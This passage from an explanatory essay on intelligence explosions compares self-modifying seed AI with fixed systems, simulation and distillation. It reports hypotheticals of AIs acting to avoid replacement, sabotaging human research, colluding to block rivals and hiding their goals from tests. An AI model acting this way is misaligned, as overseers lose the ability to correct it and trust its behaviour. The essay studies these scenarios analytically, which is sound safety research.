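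These approximations show that one unchanging algorithm can learn quite different tasks, but not that it could reach human-level ability on hardware anyone could build. AIXI's reason for staying fixed also doesn't apply to them, because any agent that can run on a real computer falls short of the maximum and could in principle be better. Hutter expects "sub-AIXIs" would probably improve themselves, since this would bring more reward. He also thinks AIXI itself would probably create clones or descendants if it believed they were useful for its goals, so even the ideal fixed agent might build other agents.

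If intelligence has a maximum, whether its growth looks like an explosion depends on how it's measured. Hutter compares it to chess, where perfect play exists but is far out of reach. A program's score could climb from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 of perfect play, which looks like slowing down. On the scale 1/(1 − score), those scores become 10, 100 and 1,000, which looks like an explosion. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but notes that in a society of near-perfect agents a tiny advantage might decide who wins. He can't rule out that humans are already near the maximum, but he doubts it. If he's right, the maximum wouldn't stop AI from going far beyond us.

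Hutter's view on hardware is a bigger problem for fixed systems. He finds an intelligence explosion implausible if total computing power stays fixed, even if the algorithms improve. That would limit a seed AI just as much as an interpreter on the same machine. Either would do better with more hardware, and many AI algorithms make better decisions with more computing power, even if their code doesn't change. Hutter adds that in realistic learning problems most of these algorithms level off before reaching the best possible decisions.

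### Many services and no self-modifying agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes a model with no single self-improving agent. In this model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, AI systems do particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part. AI research also consists of tasks. As AI systems take over more of them, AI technology improves faster, which produces better systems for the same tasks. Progress becomes more recursive as people do less of the work.

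Suppose one service writes training code, another designs chips, and a third produces test problems. Better training code can be used to train a better chip designer, faster chips speed up the production of test problems, and better test problems help train a new code writer. After one cycle, each service has a better replacement, even though none of them edited itself.

Drexler argues that automating research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in it. In his model, agents are one kind of product that the services can make, and progress doesn't depend on them. He expects superintelligent services to exist before anyone can easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, so there would be less reason to want one.

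AI has so far improved more closely to the way Drexler described than to the way Yudkowsky first described. AI companies' models speed up research without rewriting their own weights. But the systems look less like the ones Drexler described, because one general model now does many of the jobs he assigned to specialised services, often as an agent that works alone for hours.

Drexler is also optimistic about control. He argues that people can guide and monitor research from outside the central loop without slowing it down. Anthropic's difficulty in reviewing all the code that Claude writes suggests that this will be hard. He acknowledges that these services would make it easier to build dangerous agents and could help people with bad intentions.

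*Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models are becoming central to building the next models but expects the acceleration to be disappointing. It argues that an explosion needs a closed loop, gains that grow from one model to the next, and no loss of efficiency along the way. It predicts that friction will undermine all three, and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. There is plenty of friction today, such as human review and failed runs, but some of it should shrink as AI systems become more reliable, so today's friction is a weak guide to how much will remain.

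### Does "rewriting source code" describe deep learning?

When Yudkowsky described seed AI in 1999, it was natural to think of an AI as a large program written by people. A sufficiently clever AI could read through its own code, find a clumsy routine and replace it. In deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, the ability is in the network's weights, which may number in the trillions, and very little of it is in code that people wrote.

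In a 2023 forum debate, sceptics argued that the seed AI picture no longer fits. Training finds weights that work, but nobody designs them, and they don't divide into neat parts with clear purposes, so an AI that looked at its own weights would find nothing like a clumsy routine to replace. Similarly, according to the Alignment Forum's page, self-improvement would be harder for neural networks, which nobody designed for it.

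The main reply was that the sceptics had mistaken the weights for the source code. Programmers usually change a program by editing its source code and compiling it again, rather than by editing the compiled version. A neural network's weights are like the compiled version, and its source code is the code that defines its structure, collects its data, trains it and puts it to use. All of this is ordinary code, which an AI could improve without understanding any of the weights.

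The reply is right about what an AI could edit. But compiling a program may take seconds, whereas training a leading model takes months and a lot of money. Twelve rounds of rewriting and recompiling at an hour each take half a day, while twelve rounds of training at three months each take three years. So self-improvement is still possible despite the objection, but each generation takes much longer.

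Some sceptics also doubted that better code could achieve much. They compared intelligence to sorting, where any method that compares pairs of items needs about n × log(n) comparisons to sort n items in the worst case. If intelligence has a similar law, more computing power brings diminishing gains, and no algorithm can change that. Supporters answered that people learn from far less data and energy than neural networks do, so there must be much better learning methods, and evolution produced at least one of them without foresight. This is a good answer for the range between current AI and human efficiency, but it gives little evidence about what is possible beyond that.

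The need for months of training might also be temporary. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, suggests that AIs may one day understand their weights well enough to edit them. Alternatively, a fixed system based on neural networks might build the first seed AI by designing a more comprehensible kind of AI that could understand itself.

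### Would an AI want to build something better?

The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that even an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to. He starts from the standard argument that advanced AI is dangerous to people. It's hard to make a powerful system share its maker's goals (the alignment problem), and a powerful system with different goals may push its maker aside. If so, an AI that makes a more powerful AI faces the same danger. PavleMiha posted a short version of this argument on a forum in April 2023, in *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, and Salib first posted his paper the following month.

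An AI seems to have an advantage over us because it could copy its goal directly into the new system, but Salib gives two reasons why this might fail. First, if the goal is "maximise the paper clips that I make", copying it creates a competitor, because "I" then refers to the new system. Second, training often produces a different goal from the one that the designers rewarded. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a place where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the available keys before opening the last chest, as if it had learned to value keys for themselves.

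Salib imagines an AI that its makers rewarded for producing paper clips, but which came to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is more efficient, and come to value casting. The successor would be better by the standard of the original reward, but disastrous for the first AI's own goal. The first AI couldn't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody can yet interpret.

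On this view, what an AI does depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, see the risk in doing so, and align the improved system.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's initial estimate of danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
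| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align what it builds | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because most people can understand the risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will plateau for a time around human level, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

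Salib's argument applies to building successors, which are his first examples. He later turns to an AI that changes its own code. Several readers objected that self-improvement is different from creating a rival. He replied on the forum, as petersalib, that the risk is the same, because the improved system might not share the original's goals and would then have no reason to change back.

In practice, building a separate successor is still somewhat safer than overwriting itself for an AI. It can test the successor in a restricted environment before relying on it, and can carry on if the project fails. If it overwrites itself, it has only the tests it ran beforehand and perhaps a backup that someone else must restore. However, a clever enough successor could hide its real goals during the tests.

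Readers also suggested low-risk improvements, such as faster processors, more copies of the same AI, or small changes with a backup after each. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but argues that a very fast mind might develop new priorities and that copies might compete. He seems to underestimate how far an AI could get with such changes. An AI that ran 100 times as fast could do a century of alignment research in a year, and then build a successor more safely.

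Another objection is that even if nine out of ten AIs refused to build something better, the tenth could still start an intelligence explosion if it didn't care about keeping its goals. Salib answers that the first few AIs able to build something better might cooperate to prevent this, for example by showing each other their code, and might even sabotage human research. That's possible, but they would have to find and stop every exception.

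An AI might also gamble on building a successor that may not share its goals. Suppose there's a 90% chance that people will replace the AI within a year with a model that doesn't share its goals. If it does nothing, its goals have a 10% chance of surviving, so it would do better to build a successor with a 40% chance of both sharing its goals and avoiding replacement. Salib himself points out that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, so this situation may be common.

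*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that AIs will improve themselves if they can, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more intelligence. Hutter thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that AIs won't be inclined to improve themselves, though he doesn't consider this very likely. Current models help build their successors when people ask them to, but this isn't evidence of what they would choose for themselves.

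Salib acknowledges in a footnote that his argument covers only AIs with some model of their own goals. For fixed systems, this is the argument's biggest gap. A narrow tool that designs better AI systems, with no awareness of itself, would not be deterred by any threat they might pose to it, and Salib calls the attempt to build such tools "a serious danger". Many of Drexler's services would be tools of this kind. A fixed system could therefore help to start an explosion that a self-aware seed AI would have refused to start.

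### How much of the distinction is left

Whether an explosion could start depends little on the difference between seed AI and fixed systems, and more on whether the improved system does the next round of improving. If the original system always does this work, its own ability limits how far the process can go. The process can continue if each new system takes over, even if no system ever changes its own program.

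One Arbital commenter sees "no meaningful distinction" between self-modification and AI systems that design AI systems. The commenter argues that if an AI has begun designing new systems against its makers' wishes, the makers have already lost control of it, and it hardly matters whether the new system replaces the old one.

A reply defends the distinction for practical reasons. A well-funded organisation that reached advanced AI by running algorithms it understands on a huge amount of hardware could watch what the AI was doing. It might lose that understanding once AI systems began inventing the algorithms. The reply cites Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, which improved itself somewhat, though Lenat had to handle every problem of control.

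This is a good reason to prefer algorithms that people understand, but an algorithm can be fixed without anyone understanding it. Researchers still can't explain most of what a frozen language model's weights do. Freezing the weights guarantees that the model people are using is the same one they tested, which is valuable for safety, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the systems that the model helps to build.

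The two kinds of system also differ in speed. A seed AI that could rewrite its own thinking in place might complete a cycle in minutes, while a fixed system that has to train a successor might need months. If both were possible, the seed AI could start later and still finish first.

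## How a fixed system could reach an explosion by simulation and observation

A fixed system could also try to benefit from a seed AI without changing its own program. It might run a seed AI inside a simulation and use the designs it produces, or it might watch a real one and copy it.

### A seed AI inside a simulation

Suppose engineers write a simulator, a program that imitates a whole computer, and load a seed AI onto the simulated computer. The seed AI improves itself as it would on a real machine. From time to time, the simulator pauses, copies out the seed AI's latest learning program, and uses it to work on its owners' problems.

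Simulation takes time. Let s be the slowdown factor, the number of steps that the real computer (the host) has to take for each step inside the simulation. If the simulated computer is nominally as fast as the host, then:

host time = s × simulated time

In the earlier example of 10% gains every week, an AI reached 100 times its starting level in 49 weeks. If s is 20, the host needs 980 weeks, or nearly 19 years. Every gain still occurs, but each takes 20 times as long.

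Hardware is different. Suppose the seed AI "builds" more simulated computers until it has 1,000 of them. Inside the simulation it now has 1,000 times the computing power, but the host has to carry out every one of those operations. Each simulated second used to take the host 20 seconds, and now it takes 20,000, or about five and a half hours. The host does no more work per second than it did before. If m is the factor by which simulated computing power has grown, then:

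host time = s × m × simulated time

This matters most when generation times are shrinking. In the earlier example, where the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, 49 generations fit into just under four years. The same speedup can happen inside a simulation if it comes from better software, which needs fewer steps and so leaves the host less to compute. Extra simulated hardware doesn't help, because the host must still compute the same number of steps.

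| Why each generation takes half as long | Simulated time for 49 generations | Host time if s = 1 | Host time if s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Just under 4 years | Just under 4 years | Just under 80 years |
| More simulated hardware | Just under 4 years | 98 years | 1,960 years |

The arithmetic is not in the literature, but Chalmers and Hutter both state the principle behind it. Chalmers notes that the host's speed and capacity limit any AI in a virtual world, including how far it can amplify itself. Hutter imagines a virtual society running on a fixed amount of computing. Its members could duplicate objects and direct their own evolution far more easily than we can, but would find it hard or impossible to build faster computers. He doubts that better algorithms alone could produce an explosion, so he would presumably be sceptical of the first row of the table.

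The design of a simulated chip could still be useful outside the simulation. If the simulated physics is accurate enough, the owners could have the chip made and install it in the host, which would make everything in the simulation run faster. But the hardware half of the loop would then depend on real factories and move only as fast as they do.

Simulating physics accurately takes a lot of computing power, and Chalmers considers a less demanding arrangement that is closer to how video games work. One program runs a simple world, and separate programs run the minds in it. An AI that examined its simulated body would not find its brain there, so it could not rewrite it, and it might reasonably conclude that its mind was not physical. It might build computers inside its world and design new AI on them, but those would have the same limits as any other simulated hardware. For a seed AI to improve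 itself in this arrangement, the engineers would have to give it a special way to read and change its own program, which is easy enough to provide but wouldn't arise by accident.

### What comes out of the simulation

Chalmers discusses virtual worlds mainly as a safety measure. He concludes that they could help people study early AI systems but almost certainly couldn't hold a superintelligence that wanted to get out. He also argues that an explosion that let nothing out would be "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI that is useful to us must have some effect on us, and even looking at it lets out information. The same point applies to any use of a simulation, so a fixed system that simulated a seed AI would learn nothing from it without reading the results.

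The results may be difficult to interpret. Hutter imagines people watching a virtual society whose computers keep getting faster. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse statistical properties, such as how much heat the machines gave off. He suspects that by then they would no longer associate what they saw with intelligence.

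He also argues from information theory that an advanced society would have good reasons to compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. A zipped novel, for example, already looks like gibberish in a text editor. Hutter says people could still follow a slowed-down recording if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, which he thinks unlikely.

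Unlike Hutter's observers, a simulator can pause the simulation at any point and save every detail, so falling behind isn't a problem. It may not understand what it has saved, but it doesn't always need to. If the tenth-generation AI writes a program that sorts a million files, the simulator can run the program and check that the files are in order without knowing how the AI came up with it. A plan to reform a country's pension system would be much harder to check, and nobody would know for decades whether it had worked. The useful results of a simulated explosion would therefore be mostly things that are easy to test, at least at first.

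Hutter also considers a case in which extra computing speeds up the simulated minds and their surroundings equally. The minds inside would notice nothing, and people outside would see only noise. He asks whether an intelligence explosion would then have happened at all. By the definition used here, it would have if the later systems were more capable, and pausing the simulation to test them could show whether they were.

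### Is emulating a seed AI different from having one?

A simulated storm leaves the computer dry, but a simulated calculator really does add, because a sum is information and is equally correct wherever it comes from. Designs, programs and proofs are information too, and they are most of what a seed AI would produce. So if an emulation of a seed AI writes a better learning program, the program is really better. (A simulated chip factory, on the other hand, makes no chips.)

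Chalmers uses a similar idea when he argues that emulating a human brain would give us AI. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that such an emulation might behave like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside for the purposes of his argument by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. The same answer works here, because the emulated seed AI's designs would work equally well whether or not it understood anything.

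Anyone who emulates a seed AI therefore has a seed AI. The simulator has the advantages of running it more slowly and letting its owners pause it, save every version and go back to an earlier one. But someone still has to create the seed AI, because the simulator can't run it without its program. If no self-improving system had undergone an intelligence explosion before, the simulated one would be the first.

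The arrangement may not last long either. Once the owners trust a version, they can make it s times as fast by running it directly on the host. They would have a strong incentive to do this, especially if a competitor already had, and the seed AI would then no longer be simulated.

A coarse model avoids most of the computation but also loses most of the benefit. Yudkowsky has often used chess to explain why. An amateur playing a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make. Anyone who could predict every move could play those moves, and so would be as good as the grandmaster. Similarly, a system that could predict the source code of a seed AI's tenth version could design that version itself.

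A predictor wouldn't necessarily have to go through the same steps as the seed AI. For example, it could skip the seed AI's failed experiments if it had a quicker way to find the successful ones. But a predictor that could do this would already be an excellent designer of AI, and wouldn't need to simulate another one.

### Predictors that end up modelling an AI

A predictor can start modelling a seed AI without anyone deliberately loading one into it. Language models are the obvious case because they begin as pure predictors, trained only to continue text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares such a model to a system that predicts what a camera will show next. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world become web pages and then training data. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor needs some model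 of the world as well as of the writer. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings fairly closely and distant things only roughly, because extra detail improves the predictions less and less.

On this view a prompt works as evidence, and the predictor responds to it in three steps:

1. It treats the prompt as something that somebody has observed.
2. It infers what kind of world would probably have led to that observation.
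3. It predicts what would come next in such a world.

An advanced AI can enter at the second step even if the prompt never mentions AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. The players would most likely have been human grandmasters in 1990 but almost certainly computers in 2022, so predicting the next move in the 2022 game would mean predicting a computer.

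The same thing can happen with research. Suppose a prompt describes a complete solution to some famous problem, published next year. The predictor assigns a 1% chance that an AI capable of solving the problem will exist by then, and a 50% chance that such an AI would actually solve it. Without the AI, people would have a 0.1% chance. These invented figures imply that if the solution exists, there is about an 83% chance that an AI wrote it. To continue the text, the predictor should therefore mostly predict what that AI would write.

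Hubinger and colleagues saw a small sign of this when they asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family, to continue an article about the future of AI. After several bland paragraphs, it ended by saying that "an AI writer" had written the article. When they instead asked for the author at the top of the page, it gave the name Sophia. The model may have detected that its own text read like an AI's. They acknowledge that this evidence is weak, because OpenAI had trained the model further in ways that might have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

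### How good would the predicted AI be?

Asking a predictor to imitate a superintelligence doesn't make it one. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to asking a human researcher to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. They think it would be unwise to trust that person, who would still have only human abilities. They advise against asking a model for more than it can deliver, since this raises the chance that it will imitate a dangerous AI without making it more capable. This is a serious limit on reaching an intelligence explosion by simulation, because a predictor that can't design a better AI still won't be able to when it imitates somebody who can, however convincing the imitation is.

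A coarse answer would often also be the best one available. To predict what a newspaper will print on the day a self-improving AI appears, the predictor mainly has to model journalists. It needs the AI's name and a few reactions from politicians, but not the AI's source code. A detailed model of the AI would use a lot of computing and hardly change the prediction.

The predictor might not predict the future at all. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of the time mostly wrote as if from the present, whatever date they were given. When the researchers asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022, including ones it had accepted with an earlier date. It seemed to treat text from the future as fiction, though its answers were erratic, and it sometimes accepted an article dated 2100 after rejecting the same article dated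 2050. A model like that would probably continue a report from 2050 by writing science fiction.

Current models are much more capable, but they are further from being pure predictors because companies train them extensively with rewards. Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure whether their account would fit models trained this way. It probably fits best before training with rewards starts.

### Improvement by asking questions

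A fixed predictor might be part of a loop that leads to an explosion if people kept asking it the right questions. Adam Jermyn, one of Hubinger's co-authors, considers something close to this in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*. People could ask a predictor for the next five years of research, then tell it that this research exists today and ask for the following five years, and so on. Ten rounds would give them fifty years of research without any change to the predictor.

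Jermyn rejects the idea on safety grounds. If five years of research appeared overnight, by far the most likely explanation would be a powerful AI. From the second round onwards, the predictor would probably be imitating that AI, which might be deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer to ask many separate questions at once, each about a short and fairly ordinary future. This produces a lot of parallel research, but not the long chain of discoveries, each building on the last, that makes up an intelligence explosion.

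Jermyn also describes how a single question could lead a predictor to imitate an advanced AI. The question might be about the distant future, when such an AI may well exist, or set conditions that only an AI could plausibly meet. One prompt in the earlier post *Conditioning Generative Models* describes a world where the first AI to pass a certain test has been promised full control of the weapons and factories. The text that follows begins with someone introducing herself as Alice, the world's best alignment researcher. A good predictor should give real weight to the possibility that Alice isn't human.

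Simulating long stretches of history may take less computing than it seems. A reply under Jermyn's follow-up post points out that a model that steps through time needs twice the computing for twice the history, but a cleverer model can take shortcuts and need less than that. Such shortcuts surely exist for many things. Predicting a mathematical discovery, for example, doesn't require simulating 50 years of weather. But the predictor can't skip the work of making the discovery itself unless it has a faster way to make it.

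Steven Byrnes proposed a more direct loop in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 forum post. His oracle, an AI that only answers questions, models the world without a concept of itself. It may know from the news that a computer in Mexico is running an interesting AI, but it doesn't know that it is that AI. To get a cure for cancer, people would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, then read the cure from that scenario.

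People could improve this oracle by asking it about itself in the third person. Byrnes imagines showing it a giant mirror and asking how scientists might make this type of system better. If the answer is good, they build the better version and ask again. The oracle never changes its own code, so each version is a fixed system. This is the same loop as an AI company using one model to help build the next, except that the oracle doesn't represent itself as part of it.

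Such an oracle can't predict itself perfectly, because it would have to simulate itself, including the part doing the simulating, and so on forever. Byrnes accepts that it would have to use a rough model of itself instead. A rough model is good enough for suggesting improvements, just as engineers improve cars without simulating every atom.

Commenters doubted that anyone could build an oracle without self-knowledge. One argued that a system predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so training might well produce self-knowledge, and nobody could tell in advance. Byrnes conceded that one of his own examples of a self-unaware system didn't obviously work. The objection is a problem for his claim that the oracle would be safe, but it matters much less to whether the loop would work, because a self-aware oracle could answer the question about the mirror just as well.

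Yudkowsky had made a deeper objection to oracles in general in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), responding to people who often suggested building a superintelligence that just answers questions and thought it would need no goals. He argued that good answers are rare among all possible answers, so something has to search for them very effectively. An oracle would need to choose how to think, decide what information to collect, and improve its own code until it was clever enough. It might modify itself a billion times before answering its first question. If so, an oracle would have to be a seed AI and could not be an alternative to one.

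Judging by language models, he was partly right. These models need an enormous amount of optimisation before they can answer hard questions, but a separate training procedure does it before anyone asks them anything, and the finished model can then stay frozen. So an oracle doesn't have to rewrite itself to be very capable, although one far above human level might still need something to improve it.

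In an extreme case, a predictor contains advanced minds whatever the question is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this case in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016). The universal prior is the rule that AIXI uses to weigh programs as explanations of its data. Some quite short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent life might evolve in some of those. If the inhabitants of one such universe worked out that somebody was using the universal prior to make decisions, they could arrange their universe so that the program describing it made correct predictions for a long time and then, at an important moment, made one that served their interests.

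Shorter programs get more weight, so if this strange explanation were ten bits shorter than the straightforward one, it would have 1,024 times the weight. Nobody knows which would be shorter. The argument also depends on unlimited computing, since the predictor has to run entire universes. A real predictor has limited computing, and simulating billions of years of alien history is a very inefficient way to predict the next word. Christiano's case still shows that an ideal predictor, with a fixed program and a harmless task, could run superhuman minds that nobody asked for.

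### Copying a real self-improving system

A fixed system could watch somebody else's seed AI and copy its outputs, methods or design. Watching a real seed AI takes far less computing than simulating one, but it is possible only if somebody else has one.

Copying a seed AI's design is the most useful, since anyone with its complete code and weights and the computers to run them has a seed AI. Copying its methods is the next most useful, because methods can carry over to new tasks, as the hyperagents' improvement procedure did. Outputs are usually the easiest to get. Anyone who can ask an AI questions can collect its answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

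Distillation works better than one might expect. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tested it on images of handwritten digits in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A large network made 67 mistakes on the test, and a smaller one made 146. When they trained the smaller one to match the large one's outputs, it made only 74. The outputs were probabilities, which carry more information than a plain answer. They might show that a certain 2 looks a little like a 3. In one version, the small network saw no 3s in training, but after a simple adjustment it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

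DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did something similar with reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its large R1 model solved 79.8% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models on them. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6%, slightly fewer than R1. When DeepSeek tried to teach a model of the same size to reason by trial and error, as it had taught R1, it solved only 47.0%. For a small model, copying a strong reasoner worked much better than learning by trial and error. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier might still take stronger base models and more trial and error.

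Copies can also look better than they are. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the smaller models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had gained little or no ability on tasks that were rare in the training data. DeepSeek's small models probably did better because they learned from long, worked solutions in a field where answers are easy to check.

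A model's outputs can pass on traits that people can't see in them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model that favoured owls write lists of numbers. After training on those numbers, a second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. This worked only when both models started from the same base or a very similar one. A system that copies a seed AI's outputs could acquire some of its goals along with its skills.

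### When a copy can beat the original

An imitator can outperform its sources if they make different mistakes. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, which is beginner level. The model performed at a rating of about 1,500 when it always played the move it considered most likely, which in effect took a vote among the players. If three players each find the best move 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them find it about 65% of the time, and larger groups do better. The model's advantage over the players disappeared when the training games were less varied.

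This is not much help to a system that copies a single seed AI, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes and a vote among their answers would just confirm them.

The more powerful way for a copier to surpass its source is to stop imitating it. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from human games, then defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues, reports that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It could learn from self-play because the rules of Go determine who has won. A copier with its own way of measuring success can keep improving after it has learned everything its source can teach it, but by then it is running its own improvement loop.

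A pure copier also lags behind the seed AI it copies. Suppose the seed AI produces a new generation every week, each 10% more capable than the last, and the copier needs ten weeks to collect its outputs and train on them. The seed AI will always be about 2.6 times as capable as the copy. If the seed AI's generation time falls to one day, it goes through 70 generations in those ten weeks and becomes nearly 800 times as capable as the copy.

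Small losses also matter if each generation learns by copying the one before. Suppose each system keeps 90% of its predecessor's ability and then improves what it kept by 10%. It ends up at 99% of its predecessor's level, so ability slowly declines over the generations. Ability would rise only if each system kept more than about 91%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a chain of copies could fail to improve because the copying is slightly too inaccurate.

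### Does improvement need contact with the world?

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, argues in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that a simulated seed AI would need more than computing power, the only requirement considered so far. In his view, intelligence develops through constant interaction with an environment, so an AI sealed inside a computer would have no way to become superintelligent.

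In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) makes a more detailed case with current AI in mind. He accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but doubts that automating AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence in everything else. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most jobs there is nothing suitable to practise on. The internet is full of advice about negotiating, running a company and winning elections, but it contains very few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work itself.

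A common answer is that future AI will learn from much less data. Reed replies that this doesn't help if there is no relevant data at all. Another answer is that AI could practise in simulations, to which he has two objections. The first is that an isolated AI can't tell whether it is really improving at something it has never done. It can only raise its test scores, and by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed points out that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on this benchmark, so some of its gains may be smaller than they look.

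Reed's second objection is that some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. Nobody, including the customers, knows what millions of customers would pay for a new product until it is on sale. He compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make the plan useless within five minutes.

The argument is strong for business, politics and anything else that depends on how people react. It is much weaker where the rules are completely known. AlphaGo Zero practised only in simulation, and its skill carried over to real games because the simulated games had the same rules. Mathematics and a good deal of programming are similar. AI research falls in between. It needs many experiments, but most of them involve training models and measuring the results, which can be done inside a data centre. So even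 if Reed is right, an isolated AI might become far better than people at designing AI while remaining poor at politics. That would be the kind of lopsided explosion that Chalmers worries about.

Reed also considers whether such an AI could invent a superb method for learning on the job, then learn everything else within moments of leaving the data centre. He doubts it, because the AI would lack a varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods. This seems to be his least convincing step. A method that let an AI learn thousands of unfamiliar games and simulated tasks very quickly would probably let it learn real tasks faster than today's models do, even if the method was far from perfect.

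### Could cleverer scientists speed up slow experiments?

An AI with full access to the world could still be held back by how long experiments take. Loosemore and Goertzel agree that some things can't be hurried by adding more workers, but they argue that it's hard to know in advance which experiments are like that. An AI studying how silicon crystals form might not have to wait for a whole crystal to grow. It could perhaps design a tiny experiment that gave the same information much sooner.

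Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument is that research today is held back by a shortage of scientists rather than by the speed of experiments. Companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. If we doubled the number of scientists, some of the new ones would surely find faster ways to do experiments. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we had run out of scientists just as experiments reached their greatest possible speed. They conclude that the physical limits are still some way off, though they admit that nobody knows where.

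This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't establish how much. A shortage of scientists shows that more scientists would help now, but experiments could still become the main constraint once there were millions of AI scientists. By Amdahl's law, a project with ten months of thinking and two months of waiting for experiments would be only about six times as fast if the thinking became 1,000 times as fast. To make the whole project 100 times as fast, the experiments would have to take a little over three days instead of two months. Clever design might achieve that for crystals, but it seems much less likely for a trial of whether a drug prevents heart disease over 20 years.

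Loosemore and Goertzel themselves express a similar reservation. They suggest that an AI with 1,000 times human intelligence might produce the next thousand years of science and technology in one year, but only if the speed of physical experiments didn't become a significant factor.

Their reply is also of little use to a simulated seed AI, which has no laboratory. Inside a simulation, an experiment can only reveal what follows from the physics the programmers put in. If they left out some effect in a new material, no simulated experiment will find it. A system that watches a real seed AI doesn't have this problem, because the designs it copies already reflect whatever the seed AI learned from its experiments.

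## Whether simulation can predict an intelligence explosion

People might simulate a seed AI to get a warning rather than a design, just as engineers simulate bridges in storms. A simulated bridge collapse hurts nobody, but an intelligence explosion is harder to simulate safely because it consists mostly of discoveries, and discoveries made in a simulation also work outside it.

### A forecast or the thing itself

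Suppose a laboratory has written a seed AI and wants to know what would happen if it ran. The laboratory could emulate the AI on a sealed computer and examine the fiftieth generation. If that generation were far above human ability, the emulation would already have created a superhuman AI. The laboratory would have caused the first intelligence explosion by trying to predict it, and could at most forecast a second one.

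The laboratory could instead use a coarse model, such as a growth curve, which takes a second to run and can't start an intelligence explosion. But whether the curve shows an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. The modeller has to assume a value for this, even though it is what the laboratory wanted to find out.

Nobody seems to have stated this dilemma about intelligence explosions specifically, but both parts of it are familiar. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who attributes the limits of prediction to the exponentially growing resources that exact simulation requires and to the errors that build up in simplified models.

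Each half is a little too strong. If the emulated AI gets stuck after three generations and stays stuck, no explosion has happened, and the laboratory has learned something fairly reliable about that AI. An exact simulation can therefore give a "no" as a forecast, though it can give a "yes" only by producing the event. (Even the "no" isn't final, since the AI might get unstuck the day after the laboratory stops watching.)

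Modellers using a coarse model can sometimes measure its crucial number, as Fermi's team did before the first reactor became self-sustaining. But neutrons behave the same way on both sides of the threshold, whereas improvements to an AI differ from one another, and the fortieth might be far harder to find than the fourth.

Small errors also matter a great deal near a threshold. In the toy model where each improvement leads to k others, one idea from outside yields 1/(1 − k) improvements in total. Suppose the laboratory measures k as 0.97, give or take 0.05. The total is 12.5 improvements if the true figure is 0.92, but grows without limit if it is 1.02. Errors also grow with the number of generations predicted. A model with gains of 10% per generation predicts a 107-fold improvement after 49 generations, but if the true gain is between 8% and 12%, the result could be anywhere from 43-fold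 to 258-fold.

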